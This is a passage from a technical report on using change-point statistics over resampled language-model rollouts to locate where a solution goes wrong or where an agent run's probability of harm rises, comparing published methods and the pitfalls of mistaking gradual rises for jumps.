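Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, used this model to look for the sentence where a language model's solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong. The outcome measured is a wrong answer, so applying the method to harm is an extrapolation. Merck tested it on ten incorrect solutions by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, to problems that R1 version solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The dataset already held 100 rollouts for every sentence, whereas Merck's detector uses 100 for a whole solution and places each one where the expected information about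 the error's location is greatest.

In Merck's model, the probability of a *correct* answer drops from p₁ to p₂ at an unknown sentence, with a uniform prior over sentences. The prior for p₁ is Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 0.5 and fairly wide. The prior for p₂ is Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 0.05 and 95% of its probability below 0.15. Merck thus assumes that a solution rarely recovers from its main error.

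This second prior is why so few rollouts are enough. Suppose the investigator has run only one rollout, from a sentence in the middle. If it gives a correct answer, the odds that the drop is still to come rise by a factor of 0.5/0.05, or 10. If it gives a wrong answer, the odds that the drop has already happened rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. With Beta(1, 1) for both levels, a single rollout would not change the odds, because either result would be equally likely before and after the drop.

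In the clearest case, the model was counting how often the digit 4 appears in a range of numbers. The detector picked the sentence in which the model wrote that no number from 481 to 488 has a 4 in the units place, which overlooks 484. Merck developed the detector on this problem alone. Merck did not change the settings after seeing some poor detections on the other nine problems, so those nine are a fairer test. However, Merck reports no error rate for them.

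The same prior can give misleading results when a curve has more than one drop. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 for five sentences, 0.4 for the next five and 0 for the last five, and ten rollouts at each sentence match these probabilities exactly. With Beta(1, 1) priors on both levels, the two drops are almost equally likely to be the change point. Merck's priors favour the second drop by about 78 to 1, even though it is smaller, because a level of 0.4 conflicts with the assumption that recovery is rare.

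The detector also has no hypothesis for a curve that stays at an intermediate level throughout. Because the probabilities of the locations have to add up to 1, it reports a change point somewhere. If exactly five of ten rollouts are correct at each of ten sentences, Merck's priors put 73% of the probability on a drop at the last sentence and 85% on a drop at one of the last two. An investigator would see a narrow interval around a drop that doesn't exist. If a flat curve with the Beta(2, 2) prior gets half of the prior probability, its posterior probability is 99.9%. Merck acknowledges that avoiding spurious detections requires tracking the probability of no change.

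For harm, an investigator would reverse the second prior to Beta(19, 1), which suits an action that makes harm nearly certain. The first prior, Beta(2, 2), would need more thought because it fits problems chosen for intermediate difficulty, while the probability of a serious harm usually starts close to zero.

### Change points in GPT-3.5's answers

Bayesian change-point detection on resampled text goes back at least to *Forking Paths*, whose sample-size check is described earlier in this report. Bigelow and colleagues studied whether a single token can change the course of an answer. As far as they know, theirs was the first work to apply change-point detection to the learning dynamics of neural networks, a term they extend to changes within a single context.

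They first had GPT-3.5 write an answer by always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and drew the 30 completions mentioned earlier for each one. A second language model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by probability to get a distribution of final answers at every position. Since most change-point software handles one number per position, they replaced each distribution with its distance from the distribution at the start. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of probabilities.

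They then fitted this series with BEAST (Bayesian Estimator of Abrupt change, Seasonal change and Trend), a package that Kaiguang Zhao developed for satellite data. Without its seasonal part, BEAST divides the series into segments and fits each with a straight line that has its own intercept and slope. *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating* (2026), which applies BEAST to heat meter data, describes the remaining noise as Gaussian with a single variance. BEAST draws many random samples of the number of change points, their positions, the lines and the noise level. The share of samples with a change at a given position is the estimated probability of a change there.

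Bigelow and colleagues counted an answer as having a change point when at least one change point was more than nine times as probable as none.

| Task | Answers with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% |
| StoryCloze (writing a story) | 7% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 27% |
| AQuA (algebra questions) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (linked factual questions) | 32% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% |
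| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% |

In one HotpotQA example, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until the 34th token. At that token the model wrongly named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and nearly all later completions gave her as the answer. This looks like a real jump, and the reasoning error explains it. In many LastLetter answers, by contrast, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model began to write the final answer, so a change point there shows only that the answer became certain as the model wrote it. The outcomes in both cases are answers to questions, not harmful acts.

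Bigelow and colleagues apply the threshold of nine to a ratio they call a Bayes factor, but the formula they give is the posterior odds. The two are equal only if the prior makes a change and no change equally likely. If a prior instead gave the same weight to every number of change points from 0 to 10, the prior odds of at least one change would be 10 to 1, and posterior odds of 9 to 1 would be slight evidence *against* a change.

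### Where the Forking Paths design goes wrong

Bigelow and colleagues report a high rate of false change points in answers where little changed. BEAST rescales each series before fitting it, so a curve that hardly moves can look like one that moves a lot. If 29 or 30 of the 30 completions agree at every position, rescaling turns an occasional disagreement into a large movement. Bigelow and colleagues dealt with this by tuning the noise prior by hand and adding Gaussian noise to the series.

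This probably removed many false alarms, but it discards information. They describe the added noise as slight and give its variance as 0.03. If 0.03 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.17. For a question with two equally likely answers, 30 completions give the distance a sampling error of about 0.13 when the starting distribution is known, so the added noise would be larger than the sampling error. It would hide moderate jumps, and rerunning the analysis with different random numbers could give a different result.

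BEAST's own sampling also varies between runs, so *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) kept only the change points that appeared consistently across several runs. It also set a minimum distance between them.

Three further weaknesses follow from a mathematical analysis of the design and are not findings of Bigelow and colleagues.

BEAST uses one noise variance for the whole series, but the variance of a fraction is about 13 times larger at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.02. Suppose an answer is uncertain for the first fifth of its length and nearly settled after that. A single variance fitted to the whole answer is then too small for the uncertain part, where the typical error is about twice the fitted standard deviation. BEAST can fit the extra noise by adding change points.

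A distance between two noisy estimates is also biased upward, because a distance can't be negative. With two equally likely answers and 30 completions for each estimate, the average distance between two estimates of the same distribution is about 0.15, although the true distance is 0. If the distribution then moves by a distance of 0.2, the average estimate rises only to about 0.23, an increase of less than half the true change.

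Any error in the starting distribution also affects every later point. Suppose the true probability of one answer is 0.5 but 18 of the 30 starting completions give it, so the estimate is 0.6. An error of at least this size happens about 36% of the time. If the probability later jumps from 0.5 to 0.7, it is 0.1 away from the estimated start both before and after, so the series doesn't show the jump. More completions at the later positions wouldn't help, because the error is in the starting estimate.

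Someone studying a harm curve can avoid all three. Each rollout is either harmful or not, so the counts of harmful rollouts at successive prefixes already form a single series. This series keeps the direction of change, needs no reference point, and has binomial noise of known size.

### A cost for each change point

A run can contain several jumps. One common approach is to choose the change points that minimise

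the sum of the segments' costs + λ × the number of change points,

where a segment's cost measures how badly one level fits it, and λ is a penalty. For rollout counts, a natural cost is −ℓ(n, m), the negative of the largest log-likelihood defined earlier. One additional split lowers the total cost by L/2, so it is worth making only if L is more than 2λ.

The penalty thus determines how many change points the investigator finds. In the series from the table above, the best split lowers the cost by 4.98. A penalty of 4.5 gives one change point, and a penalty of 5 gives none. With no penalty, the best fit gives every prefix its own level, which takes eight change points here because two neighbouring counts are equal.

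The Bayesian calculation also contains a penalty. At the best split, R is 22 and its logarithm is 3.1, so averaging over the unknown levels reduces the 4.98 by 1.9. Spreading the prior over nine splits subtracts another log 9, or 2.2. The total reduction of 4.1 is the equivalent of λ for this split.

Sixty prefixes allow 2⁵⁹ different segmentations, but there is no need to try them all. Let F(t) be the lowest cost for the first t prefixes. The last segment must begin right after some earlier prefix s, so

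F(t) = the smallest value, over s < t, of F(s) + cost(s + 1 to t) + λ,

with F(0) = −λ so that the first segment is free. The investigator computes F(1), then F(2), and so on. This considers only 1,830 possible segments.

PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, speeds this up by dropping values of s that can no longer improve the result. If F(s) + cost(s + 1 to t) is at least F(t), a segmentation with its last change at t will always do at least as well as one with its last change at s, because splitting a segment never makes the fit worse. PELT therefore gives the same answer as the full calculation. The time saved hardly matters for 60 prefixes, but it can matter for reasoning with hundreds of sentences.

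Another approach, binary segmentation, runs the scan, splits the curve at the best place, and repeats the scan on both parts. It can miss a temporary rise. Suppose the harm probability is 0.2 for 28 prefixes, 0.6 for the next four, and 0.2 for the last 28, with 20 rollouts per prefix. No single split fits this curve well. Even with no noise in the counts, the largest L is about 4.3, while the threshold for a run of this length is about 9, so the method stops without splitting the curve.

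Wild binary segmentation, which Piotr Fryzlewicz introduced in 2014, runs the scan on many randomly chosen stretches and splits at the largest value found on any of them. The first 32 prefixes contain only the rise, and L on that stretch is about 52. With 60 prefixes, an investigator can try every stretch instead of choosing at random. PELT also finds the temporary rise, since it can add both change points together. Before penalties, the two lower the quantity PELT minimizes by 28, so PELT adds them if the penalty for each is less than 14. For any of these methods, the investigator can set the threshold or penalty using simulated flat curves, as for the scan.

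### Binomial and Gaussian costs

Most change-point software uses a least-squares cost by default. This amounts to assuming Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, so a rise of 0.15 counts the same at any level. For example, suppose there are five prefixes on each side of the rise, with 20 rollouts at each. If the noise variance is set to its value at a probability of 0.5, adding a change point at the rise lowers the Gaussian cost by 2.25, whether the probability rises from 0 to 0.15 or from 0.45 to 0.60. It lowers the binomial cost by 11.0 for the rise from 0 and by 2.26 for the rise from 0.45. With a penalty of 6, the binomial cost therefore detects the first rise but not the second. This difference is important for harms whose probability starts close to zero.

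Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use PELT with a binomial cost in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They took mathematics solutions by small Qwen3 models and ran 50 rollouts from each step, a block of text between blank lines, to estimate the probability of reaching the same final answer as the original solution. For each combination of model and dataset, they simulated 1,000 flat series of realistic lengths and chose the smallest candidate penalty that produced a change point in at most 2% of them. This penalty was 5 for solutions of 11 to 15 steps and 8 for most of those with around 300 steps.

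A change point then had to pass two more tests. The first required at least a 95% probability, under Beta posteriors for the levels on either side, that the jump was larger than 0.1. The second required that only one step have a log-likelihood within two units of the best location's. Of 17,310 change points, 10,061 passed the first test and 7,563 passed both.

The location test uses a cut-off of 4 on the scale of L, which the earlier calculations suggest is too low for small jumps. This is consistent with their own simulations, where, when only one step passed, it was the right one 99% of the time for jumps of 0.30 but only 80% for jumps of 0.10.

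Du and colleagues compared this with testing each pair of neighbouring steps separately. For a simulated jump of 0.2, their method identified the exact step 73% to 77% of the time, and it marked a step in fewer than 0.04% of flat series. The separate tests found the jump 38% to 42% of the time and marked a step in 14% to 25% of flat series. On the real data, they split the 50 rollouts at each step into two halves, selected steps with one half and checked them with the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps chosen by segmentation passed the check, compared with 10% to 36% for the separate tests. This is good evidence that the changes selected by segmentation are not rollout noise, but it can't show that a curve consists of flat levels, because both halves come from the same curve.

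*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) replaced the BEAST design with a similar one. An AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study resampled two 8-billion-parameter models' answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. Repeated estimates from separate samples differed almost exactly as much as multinomial sampling predicts, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.01. Multinomial sampling extends binomial sampling to more than two outcomes, so this result supports treating rollout counts as binomial. With hundreds of samples per position, most curves became smooth apart from a few sharp changes.

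The study then used PELT to divide each curve into segments and averaged neighbouring counts within them. It chose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model to four-fifths of the samples and testing how well it predicted the rest. With 30 samples at every fourth token, the smoothed curve was about as accurate as a raw curve from 3.3 times as many samples. A penalty chosen for prediction doesn't necessarily control false change points, so an investigator who wants a stated error rate still needs to simulate flat curves.

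In this study, a least-squares cost did nearly as well as the multinomial one, adding at most 0.001 to the average error. That error measures the accuracy of the smoothed curve on multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence that least squares would do as well on small rises from near zero, where the two costs differ most.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues also found that *ruptures*, a widely used Python library for change-point detection, can replace a user's cost function without warning. Its PELT routine uses least squares instead if the function doesn't inherit from the library's base class. An investigator can catch this by checking that a rise from zero and an equal rise near 0.5 give different costs. On the questions used to develop their smoothing model, the model's 90% credible intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time. They recommend using the estimates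 without the intervals.

### Monitoring entropy during a single run

CUSUM also has an *online* form, which processes data as they arrive and raises an alarm when a change seems to have happened. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) use it to stop a model's reasoning early. At each step they prompt the model for its current answer and measure the entropy of the tokens in that answer. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. In their data, the entropy usually starts high and then falls sharply.

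They estimate the distribution of entropy before and after the fall from 100 example runs. Let Z(i) be the logarithm of how much more likely the entropy at step i is under the "after" distribution than under the "before" one. The monitor keeps a running score

S(i) = the larger of 0 and S(i − 1) + Z(i),

and stops the reasoning once the score reaches a threshold. Resetting negative scores to zero prevents a long uncertain start from delaying the alarm. Across three models and three benchmarks, this cut the number of tokens by about a tenth, while accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%.

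The method needs no rollouts from earlier prefixes and does not estimate the probability of any outcome. Entropy falls when a model settles on an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. An agent's entropy could fall in the same way whether it decides to delete a database or leave it alone. Xu and colleagues contrast their single-pass signal with estimates of success from repeated sampling. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) also applies CUSUM to entropy, using the first 64 tokens of a response and a threshold from shuffled data. Its change points also reflect how uncertain the model was about its next words, so an investigator would still need rollouts to find out whether the risk of harm changed there.

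## Why a gradual rise produces spurious and unstable change points

The tests described so far compare a harm curve with a flat one, which is usually the wrong comparison for a run that ended in harm. The curve for such a run has to reach 1, so we already know that the hypothesis of no change is false, and a test with enough rollouts will reject it whatever the shape of the rise.

A few rollouts per prefix are enough for a gradual rise to produce a spurious change point. Suppose the harm probability climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over 60 prefixes. With only two rollouts per prefix, the scan statistic L for a split in the middle is about 20 on average, while the threshold for a run of this length is about 9. If an investigator then reports a jump at step 31 with p < 0.001, the p-value is correct for the null hypothesis that the harm probability is constant. But nobody believed that hypothesis,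 and rejecting it doesn't show that the probability jumped.

The useful null hypothesis is a gradual rise, because counts that are compatible with a gradual rise give no grounds for singling out one step. *Gradual changes in functional time series* (2024) makes the related formal point that when a mean changes continuously, the classical hypothesis of equal means before and after a change point can't be formulated, since neither side has a single mean.

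Statisticians have written much less about gradual changes than about abrupt ones, as *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (2014) notes. That paper looks for the time when a previously constant quantity begins to drift. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, ask whether the mean has moved away from an earlier benchmark by more than an amount that matters in practice. Either approach could help date the start of a rise in risk. But the curve of a harmful run eventually passes every threshold below 1, so crossing a threshold doesn't show whether the rise was abrupt or gradual.

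A test against a flat curve is much less misleading on a nearly level stretch. If the probability drifts by 0.05 over 30 prefixes near the middle of the range, the expected L reaches the threshold only at roughly 500 rollouts per prefix.

A steady climb in one run's probability of harm is compatible with the martingale property. Suppose at each step the agent has a small chance of doing something that removes the danger, such as making a backup. With each step that passes without this, the run becomes slightly more likely to end in harm. When the probability of harm is 0.5, a 2.6% chance that it drops to zero is enough to balance a rise of 0.013 in all the other runs.

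A gradual curve can still fluctuate. With p(0) = 0.5, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average. If 60 steps contributed equally to that sum, each would move the curve up or down by about 0.065. No single step in such a curve accounts for most of the rise, but a model that assumes flat levels between change points will also fit change points to the larger fluctuations.

### A ramp that passes for a jump

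Suppose an investigator runs 20 rollouts at each of ten consecutive prefixes and counts 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 harmful ones, for a total of 80 out of 200. The scan gives these values.

| Split after prefix | Harmful before | Harmful after | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/20 | 78/180 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 5/40 | 75/160 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 10/60 | 70/140 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 16/80 | 64/120 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 23/100 | 57/100 | 24.7 |
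| 6 | 32/120 | 48/80 | 22.3 |
| 7 | 42/140 | 38/60 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 53/160 | 27/40 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 66/180 | 14/20 | 8.2 |

A Bonferroni correction for nine splits gives a threshold of about 7.7, and the test statistic for every split in the table exceeds it. An investigator who chose the split with the highest statistic would report that the risk rose from 0.23 to 0.57 at step 6. But the counts on either side of that step are 7 and 9, and no two neighbouring counts differ by more than 2. The smallest p-value from Fisher's test on any pair of neighbours is 0.69.

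A straight line rising by 0.067 per step comes within 0.4 of a rollout of every count. Real counts would scatter around the line by about two rollouts, so real values of L would be more jagged than these. In the earlier abrupt example, L dropped from 80.7 at the best split to 55.3 and 48.7 on either side. Here it drops only from 24.7 to 23.3 and 22.3, so a slightly different set of rollouts could easily have moved the change point.

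### Why the best split is in the middle

Take a straight ramp with total rise D and split it after a fraction w of its length. The average to the left of the split is wD/2 above the starting level, and the average to the right is (1 + w)D/2 above it. The two averages therefore differ by D/2 *wherever the split falls*. Two levels that differ by D/2 account for a variance of w(1 − w)D²/4, and the variance of the whole ramp is D²/12, so the share explained is

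3w(1 − w).

A single step fits a gradual rise best when it splits the run in the middle (w = 0.5), where it explains 75% of the variation even though the curve has no step. The fit barely worsens as the split moves away from the middle. For a real jump halfway through the run, a split that comes too early explains w/(1 − w) of the variation.

| Position of the split | Share explained, ramp | Share explained, jump at the middle |
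|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 74% | 82% |
| 0.40 | 72% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 63% | 43% |

In a run of 60 prefixes, misplacing the split by six steps lowers the share of variance it explains by 3 percentage points on the ramp and 33 on the jump. The ramp's peak in explained variance is so flat that noise determines where the largest value falls.

Simulations of a more flexible detector show a similar pattern. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) includes a small test on curves with linear trends, each simulated 1,000 times. The method reported almost no change points on very shallow trends. On a steeper trend it reported spurious ones, mostly near the middle of the slope. In two further examples they also appeared near the edges of the slope. The paper considers this fairly harmless because well-spaced steps approximate a line neatly, but it is a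 bigger problem for an investigator who wants to know which action raised the risk.

On a flat curve, the chosen split tends to fall away from the middle. According to *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025), only noise drives the choice when there is no trend, and the split can land near the boundary with a probability that doesn't vanish in large samples. A change point beside the first or last prefix is therefore a reason to suspect pure noise, and one near the middle is a reason to suspect a ramp.

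### How slowly more rollouts fix the location

For a real jump, the error in the estimated location shrinks in proportion to 1/K, as shown earlier. On a ramp, moving the split s prefixes away from the best location worsens the expected fit in proportion to Ks², instead of Ks, while the noise still grows as √(Ks). The loss of fit matches the noise when s is proportional to 1/K^(1/3), so the location error shrinks at that slower rate. With eight times as many rollouts, the error falls to an eighth of its size for a jump but only to half for a ramp.

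Bühlmann and Yu (2002) established the cube-root rate for smooth curves in work on decision trees, which split data in the same way. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (Banerjee and McKeague, 2007) confirmed the rate but corrected the distribution of the error. The earlier proof assumed that the two levels could be estimated much more accurately than the split's location. This is false on a smooth curve, because moving the split also changes both averages. For a straight ramp, the corrected spread of estimated locations is about 1.6 times as wide. A real jump needs no correction in long sequences.

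Applied to a straight ramp with evenly spaced prefixes, their theorem gives a standard deviation for the location, in steps, of about

0.51 × [16 p(1 − p)T² / (KD²)]^(1/3),

where p is the harm probability at the middle of the ramp. The theorem concerns least-squares fits but allows yes-or-no outcomes. The next table uses the ramp from 0.1 to 0.9 over 60 prefixes. A two-level fit to this ramp has levels near 0.30 and 0.70, so the last column shows the typical error for a real jump between those levels.

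| K | Standard deviation on the ramp | 95% range on the ramp | Typical error for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.2 steps | ± 14.1 | 0.16 steps |
| 20 | 5.3 steps | ± 10.4 | 0.07 steps |
| 100 | 3.1 steps | ± 6.1 | 0.01 steps |
| 800 | 1.6 steps | ± 3.0 | 0.002 steps |

Reducing the standard deviation on the ramp to one step would take about 3,000 rollouts per prefix, or 180,000 in total, and would only locate the middle of the run.

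A confidence set that assumes a jump doesn't reflect this spread. Banerjee and McKeague warn that when the true curve is smooth, change-point intervals become "misleadingly narrow". With K = 20, the fitted jump from 0.30 to 0.70 is almost four standard errors of one prefix's estimate, so a set calibrated for a jump usually contains one or two steps. But even a three-step range centred on the estimate would include the middle of this ramp only about a fifth of the time. More rollouts worsen the mismatch, because the uncertainty computed under the jump model shrinks faster than the real uncertainty.

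The parametric bootstrap has the same fault, because it simulates data with a real jump. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, also fails for the split point of a smooth curve. Banerjee and McKeague show that subsampling works if each subsample is a small fraction of the data and the investigator rescales the spread by the cube-root rate.

A split point can still be useful when the curve rises gradually. Ecologists studying phosphorus pollution in the Everglades used split points as thresholds for environmental damage, although species decline gradually as phosphorus rises. On a smooth curve, the best split is where the curve crosses the average of the two fitted levels. For a harm curve, this is a reasonable place to divide the run into a safer and a riskier part, provided nobody takes it for the step that caused the difference.

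Many real curves lie between these extremes, rising steeply over a few steps. Song, Banerjee and Kosorok (2014), in *Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification*, studied what happens as smooth curves get closer to a jump. In their simulations with one fixed, steep curve, the estimation errors behaved as they would for a real jump in small samples, followed the cube-root theory in large samples, and followed a third distribution in between. Suppose a harm probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 over three steps. With eight rollouts per prefix, even a true jump of this size has a typical location error of about three steps, so the data can't distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. With 800, each of the two prefixes partway up lies about two standard errors from the nearer level, so the slope starts to become detectable.

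### More rollouts add more change points

A model that allows several change points places more of them on a ramp as K grows. The following derivation is approximate because it ignores the small improvement from fitting noise.

Divide a ramp of T prefixes into m equal segments, each with its own flat level. The probability rises by D/m within a segment, so the fit misses by an average squared error of D²/(12m²). Let σ² be the variance of the estimate at one prefix. On the scale of L, the total misfit is TD²/(12σ²m²). Suppose the investigator charges 2 log T for each segment, which is 8.2 for 60 prefixes and so close to the scan threshold. The best number of segments minimises

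TD²/(12σ²m²) + 2m log T.

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = [TD²/(12σ² log T)]^(1/3).

Since σ² is p(1 − p)/K, the number of segments grows as K^(1/3). For the ramp from 0.1 to 0.9 over 60 prefixes, p(1 − p) averages 0.197.

| K | Segments by the formula | Best whole number | Change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 5 | 4 |
| 300 | 10.6 | 11 | 10 |

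The whole numbers come from evaluating the cost directly. At K = 8, splitting the full ramp in half improves L by about 98, but splitting one of the three 20-prefix segments improves it by only 3.6, less than the penalty of 8.2. A run with one real jump between flat levels would keep a single change point at all three values of K, apart from occasional false alarms.

The same thing happens in the ten-prefix example. Suppose an investigator triples the rollouts per prefix from K = 20 to K = 60 and gets the same fractions. With a penalty of 5 per change point on the log-likelihood scale, the best fit at K = 20 has one change point, at step 6. At K = 60, the best fit has two, at steps 3 and 6, and a fit with change points at steps 3 and 7 is almost as good.

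The harm probability really does differ between the segments, so these extra change points are not false alarms in the usual sense, and calibrating the penalty on flat curves, as Du and colleagues did, doesn't prevent them. By the formula above, with their penalty in place of log T and their 50 rollouts per step, a ramp from 0.1 to 0.9 would produce about three segments in a 13-step solution and about eight in a 300-step one. Du and colleagues also require a jump to exceed 0.1 with 95% probability. This would remove most of the changes in the 300-step solution, where each is about 0.1, but many in the 13-step solution would pass, because each is about 0.27.

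How much this matters in practice depends on how common ramps are. In *Forking Fast*, the answer curves were flat or drifted slowly between sharp changes. When Bigelow and colleagues gave each segment one flat level instead of averaging neighbouring counts within it, the gradual drift in their example became discrete steps, but the average error rose by only 0.002. So flat segments were a good approximation overall for short answers to multiple-choice questions.

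Agent runs look less favourable for change-point detection, since Shen and colleagues classified 30 of their 47 failed coding runs as erosion and only 17 as cliffs. For the weaker model, the split was 40 to 20. Other studies of reasoning disagree about the typical shape. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that Ballon and colleagues found commitment to an answer rising steadily as the model's reasoning got longer, while studies using entropy change points or probes reported sharp transitions. A change-point analysis can report a transition even when the rise is gradual, so its findings are weaker evidence of a sharp transition. These studies all cover answers or coding failures, and nobody has published the corresponding proportions for harmful acts.

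### How the choice of step changes the shape

Whether a curve has a jump depends on what the investigator counts as a step. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning before a tool call, and the probability of deletion climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over those tokens. An investigator who measures at every token sees a ramp with a slope of 0.003 per token, while one who measures once per tool call sees a jump of 0.6. Both descriptions are correct, and an investigator can use the jump to find which call to look at and the ramp to see that no particular word in the reasoning was decisive.

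Bigelow and colleagues used tokens as steps in *Forking Paths*, Macar and colleagues used sentences, and Shen and colleagues used tool calls. One study may therefore have a higher share of jumps than another only because its steps were longer.

Spacing the prefixes out has a similar effect, since measuring only every fifth prefix combines five small rises into one larger one. *Forking Fast* defines a forking point as a position where the distribution of answers differs from the one at the next measured position by more than a threshold such as 0.10. On a ramp of 0.0133 per token, no position would qualify if every token were measured, but all measured positions would qualify if only every eighth token were, because neighbouring measurements would then differ by 0.107.

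Uneven spacing can also determine where the largest change appears. Shen and colleagues' initial prefixes have five-step gaps before step 50 and ten-step gaps after it. If the chance of success fell evenly over an 80-step run, each five-step gap would contain 6% of the loss and each ten-step gap 12.5%, so a search restricted to these prefixes would place the largest drop after step 50. This doesn't seem to have dominated their results, since the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run.

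When their procedure narrows a large gap, it continues into whichever half has the larger estimated drop. On an even slope, the two halves have the same true drop, so noise determines which half is chosen each time. The procedure still ends at one step, with an estimated drop that is likely to be too large.

Wide spacing can also hide a jump. In *Forking Fast*, with 30 samples per position, the error near forking points rose from 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens to 0.094 at 8 and 0.159 at 16. It then levelled off because the analysis had effectively missed the fork. Joining distant measurements with straight lines on a plot also makes every jump look like a ramp as wide as the gap between measurements.

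### Signs of an unstable change point

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with fresh rollouts. On the 60-prefix ramp at K = 20, two independent analyses would typically place the change point about 7.5 steps apart. A jump from 0.30 to 0.70 would almost always appear at the same step both times.

Shen and colleagues ran a version of this check by simulation. They treated the isotonic fit of each of the 47 runs as the true curve, drew new outcomes from it, and repeated their measurement procedure 20 times per run. The procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in 28% of the repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. Without the stage that adds rollouts at the largest drop, it found the exact step in 16%. The simulated runs include cliffs, so the rate for gradual failures alone is presumably lower than 28%. Shen and colleagues conclude that asking for a single first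 mistake "forces a point onto a slope", and that benchmarks shouldn't score methods on naming the exact step.

An investigator who cannot run the agent again can refit the model to random subsets of the existing rollouts. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) studies this idea for decision trees. Subagging means averaging the fits from many subsamples, which smooths the fit around the split, in what Bühlmann and Yu called the instability region. If the harm curve has a clear jump, nearly all the fitted steps land in the same place, and their average still looks like a step. If the curve rises gradually, the fitted steps land in different places, and their average is a slope.

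Trimming the run is an especially useful check because it needs no new rollouts and works even when K is large. The best split of a ramp shifts when the run is trimmed, because it depends on where the examined stretch begins and ends, but a real jump stays in place. The next table shows the results of the scan on the ramp example and on the earlier example with an abrupt jump.

| Prefixes included | Ramp example | Abrupt example |
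|---|---|---|
| All ten | step 6 | step 7 |
| First seven | step 4 | step 7 |
| Last seven | steps 7 and 8 tie | step 7 |

For the ramp, the largest L is still 9.3 in the first seven prefixes and 7.5 in the last seven. Both exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 7.0 for six splits, so each analysis would report a significant change point, but in a different place.

Changing the detector can also move the estimated change point on a ramp. In the ramp example, the CUSUM and the likelihood ratio both place it at step 6, but comparing neighbouring counts gives a three-way tie between steps 3, 6 and 9. The disagreement can persist even with unlimited rollouts. On a ramp from 0 to 0.5 over 60 prefixes, least squares puts the split after prefix 30, while the binomial likelihood puts it after about prefix 26 because it gives more weight to differences near zero. On a single jump between two flat levels,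 both methods converge on the true step.

An investigator can plot the change points against a range of penalty values instead of choosing one. Fryzlewicz's paper on wild binary segmentation does this for about eight years of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. One threshold gave five change points in or around three places, while an information criterion gave two, close together. On a ramp, lowering the penalty keeps adding change points, and the earlier ones may shift as new ones appear. A large jump between flat stretches gives a single location over a wide range of penalties.

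Some curves have no obvious change. In one of Merck's mathematics problems, the model had to work out how many binary digits a hexadecimal number has. Its answer wavered between 19, which leaves out the leading zero, and 20, which counts four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit. Merck found no clear change point in this curve, although the detector always returns one. He traced the wrong answer to the model's reading of the question.

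The rollouts' step budget can also move the location of the change point. Shen and colleagues remeasured ten of their runs, giving every rollout the full 100 steps instead of the number that remained. The step with the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four. With the weaker model, it moved later in all ten. Part of an apparent late drop can therefore come from the shrinking budget, which alters the curve itself rather than just adding noise.

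None of these checks is conclusive alone. The estimated location of a small real jump also shifts under fresh rollouts when K is low. Adding rollouts should make that location settle on one step, whereas on a ramp it tends to produce more change points. A stable location does not prove that there was a jump, because with enough rollouts the best split of a ramp also stabilizes, near the middle of the stretch the investigator chose to examine.

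## Deciding whether the risk rose in one step or over many

To tell whether the risk rose in one step or gradually, an investigator has to fit both a step and a gradual rise to the same counts and compare the fits. There is some theoretical reason to expect a gradual rise. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes an agent's occasional failures on tasks it can do to gradual drift away from the productive path, with recovery less likely the further the agent drifts. Such drift would produce a gradual rise, although the failures in that paper are unfinished tasks, not harmful acts.

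### Fitting a jump and a ramp to the same counts

The ramp example had 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 harmful rollouts out of 20 at each point. The table shows twice each model's gain in log-likelihood over a flat curve, which is the same scale as L.

| Model | Free parameters | Improvement over a flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, at step 6 | 3 | 24.7 |
| Straight line from 0.1 to 0.7 | 2 | 33.2 |
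| Logistic curve | 2 | 32.8 |
| Separate level for every prefix | 10 | 33.4 |

The line fits better than the best jump by 8.5, so the data are about 70 times more likely under the line. The line also has one fewer parameter, because the jump needs two levels and a location. No model could fit much better than the line, since even a separate level for every prefix gains only another 0.2.

In the logistic curve, log[p/(1 − p)] rises by the same amount at every step. The curve always stays between 0 and 1, so it is more convenient than a line when a run's harm probability comes close to either limit. These ten counts can't distinguish the curve from the line, but both are gradual rises.

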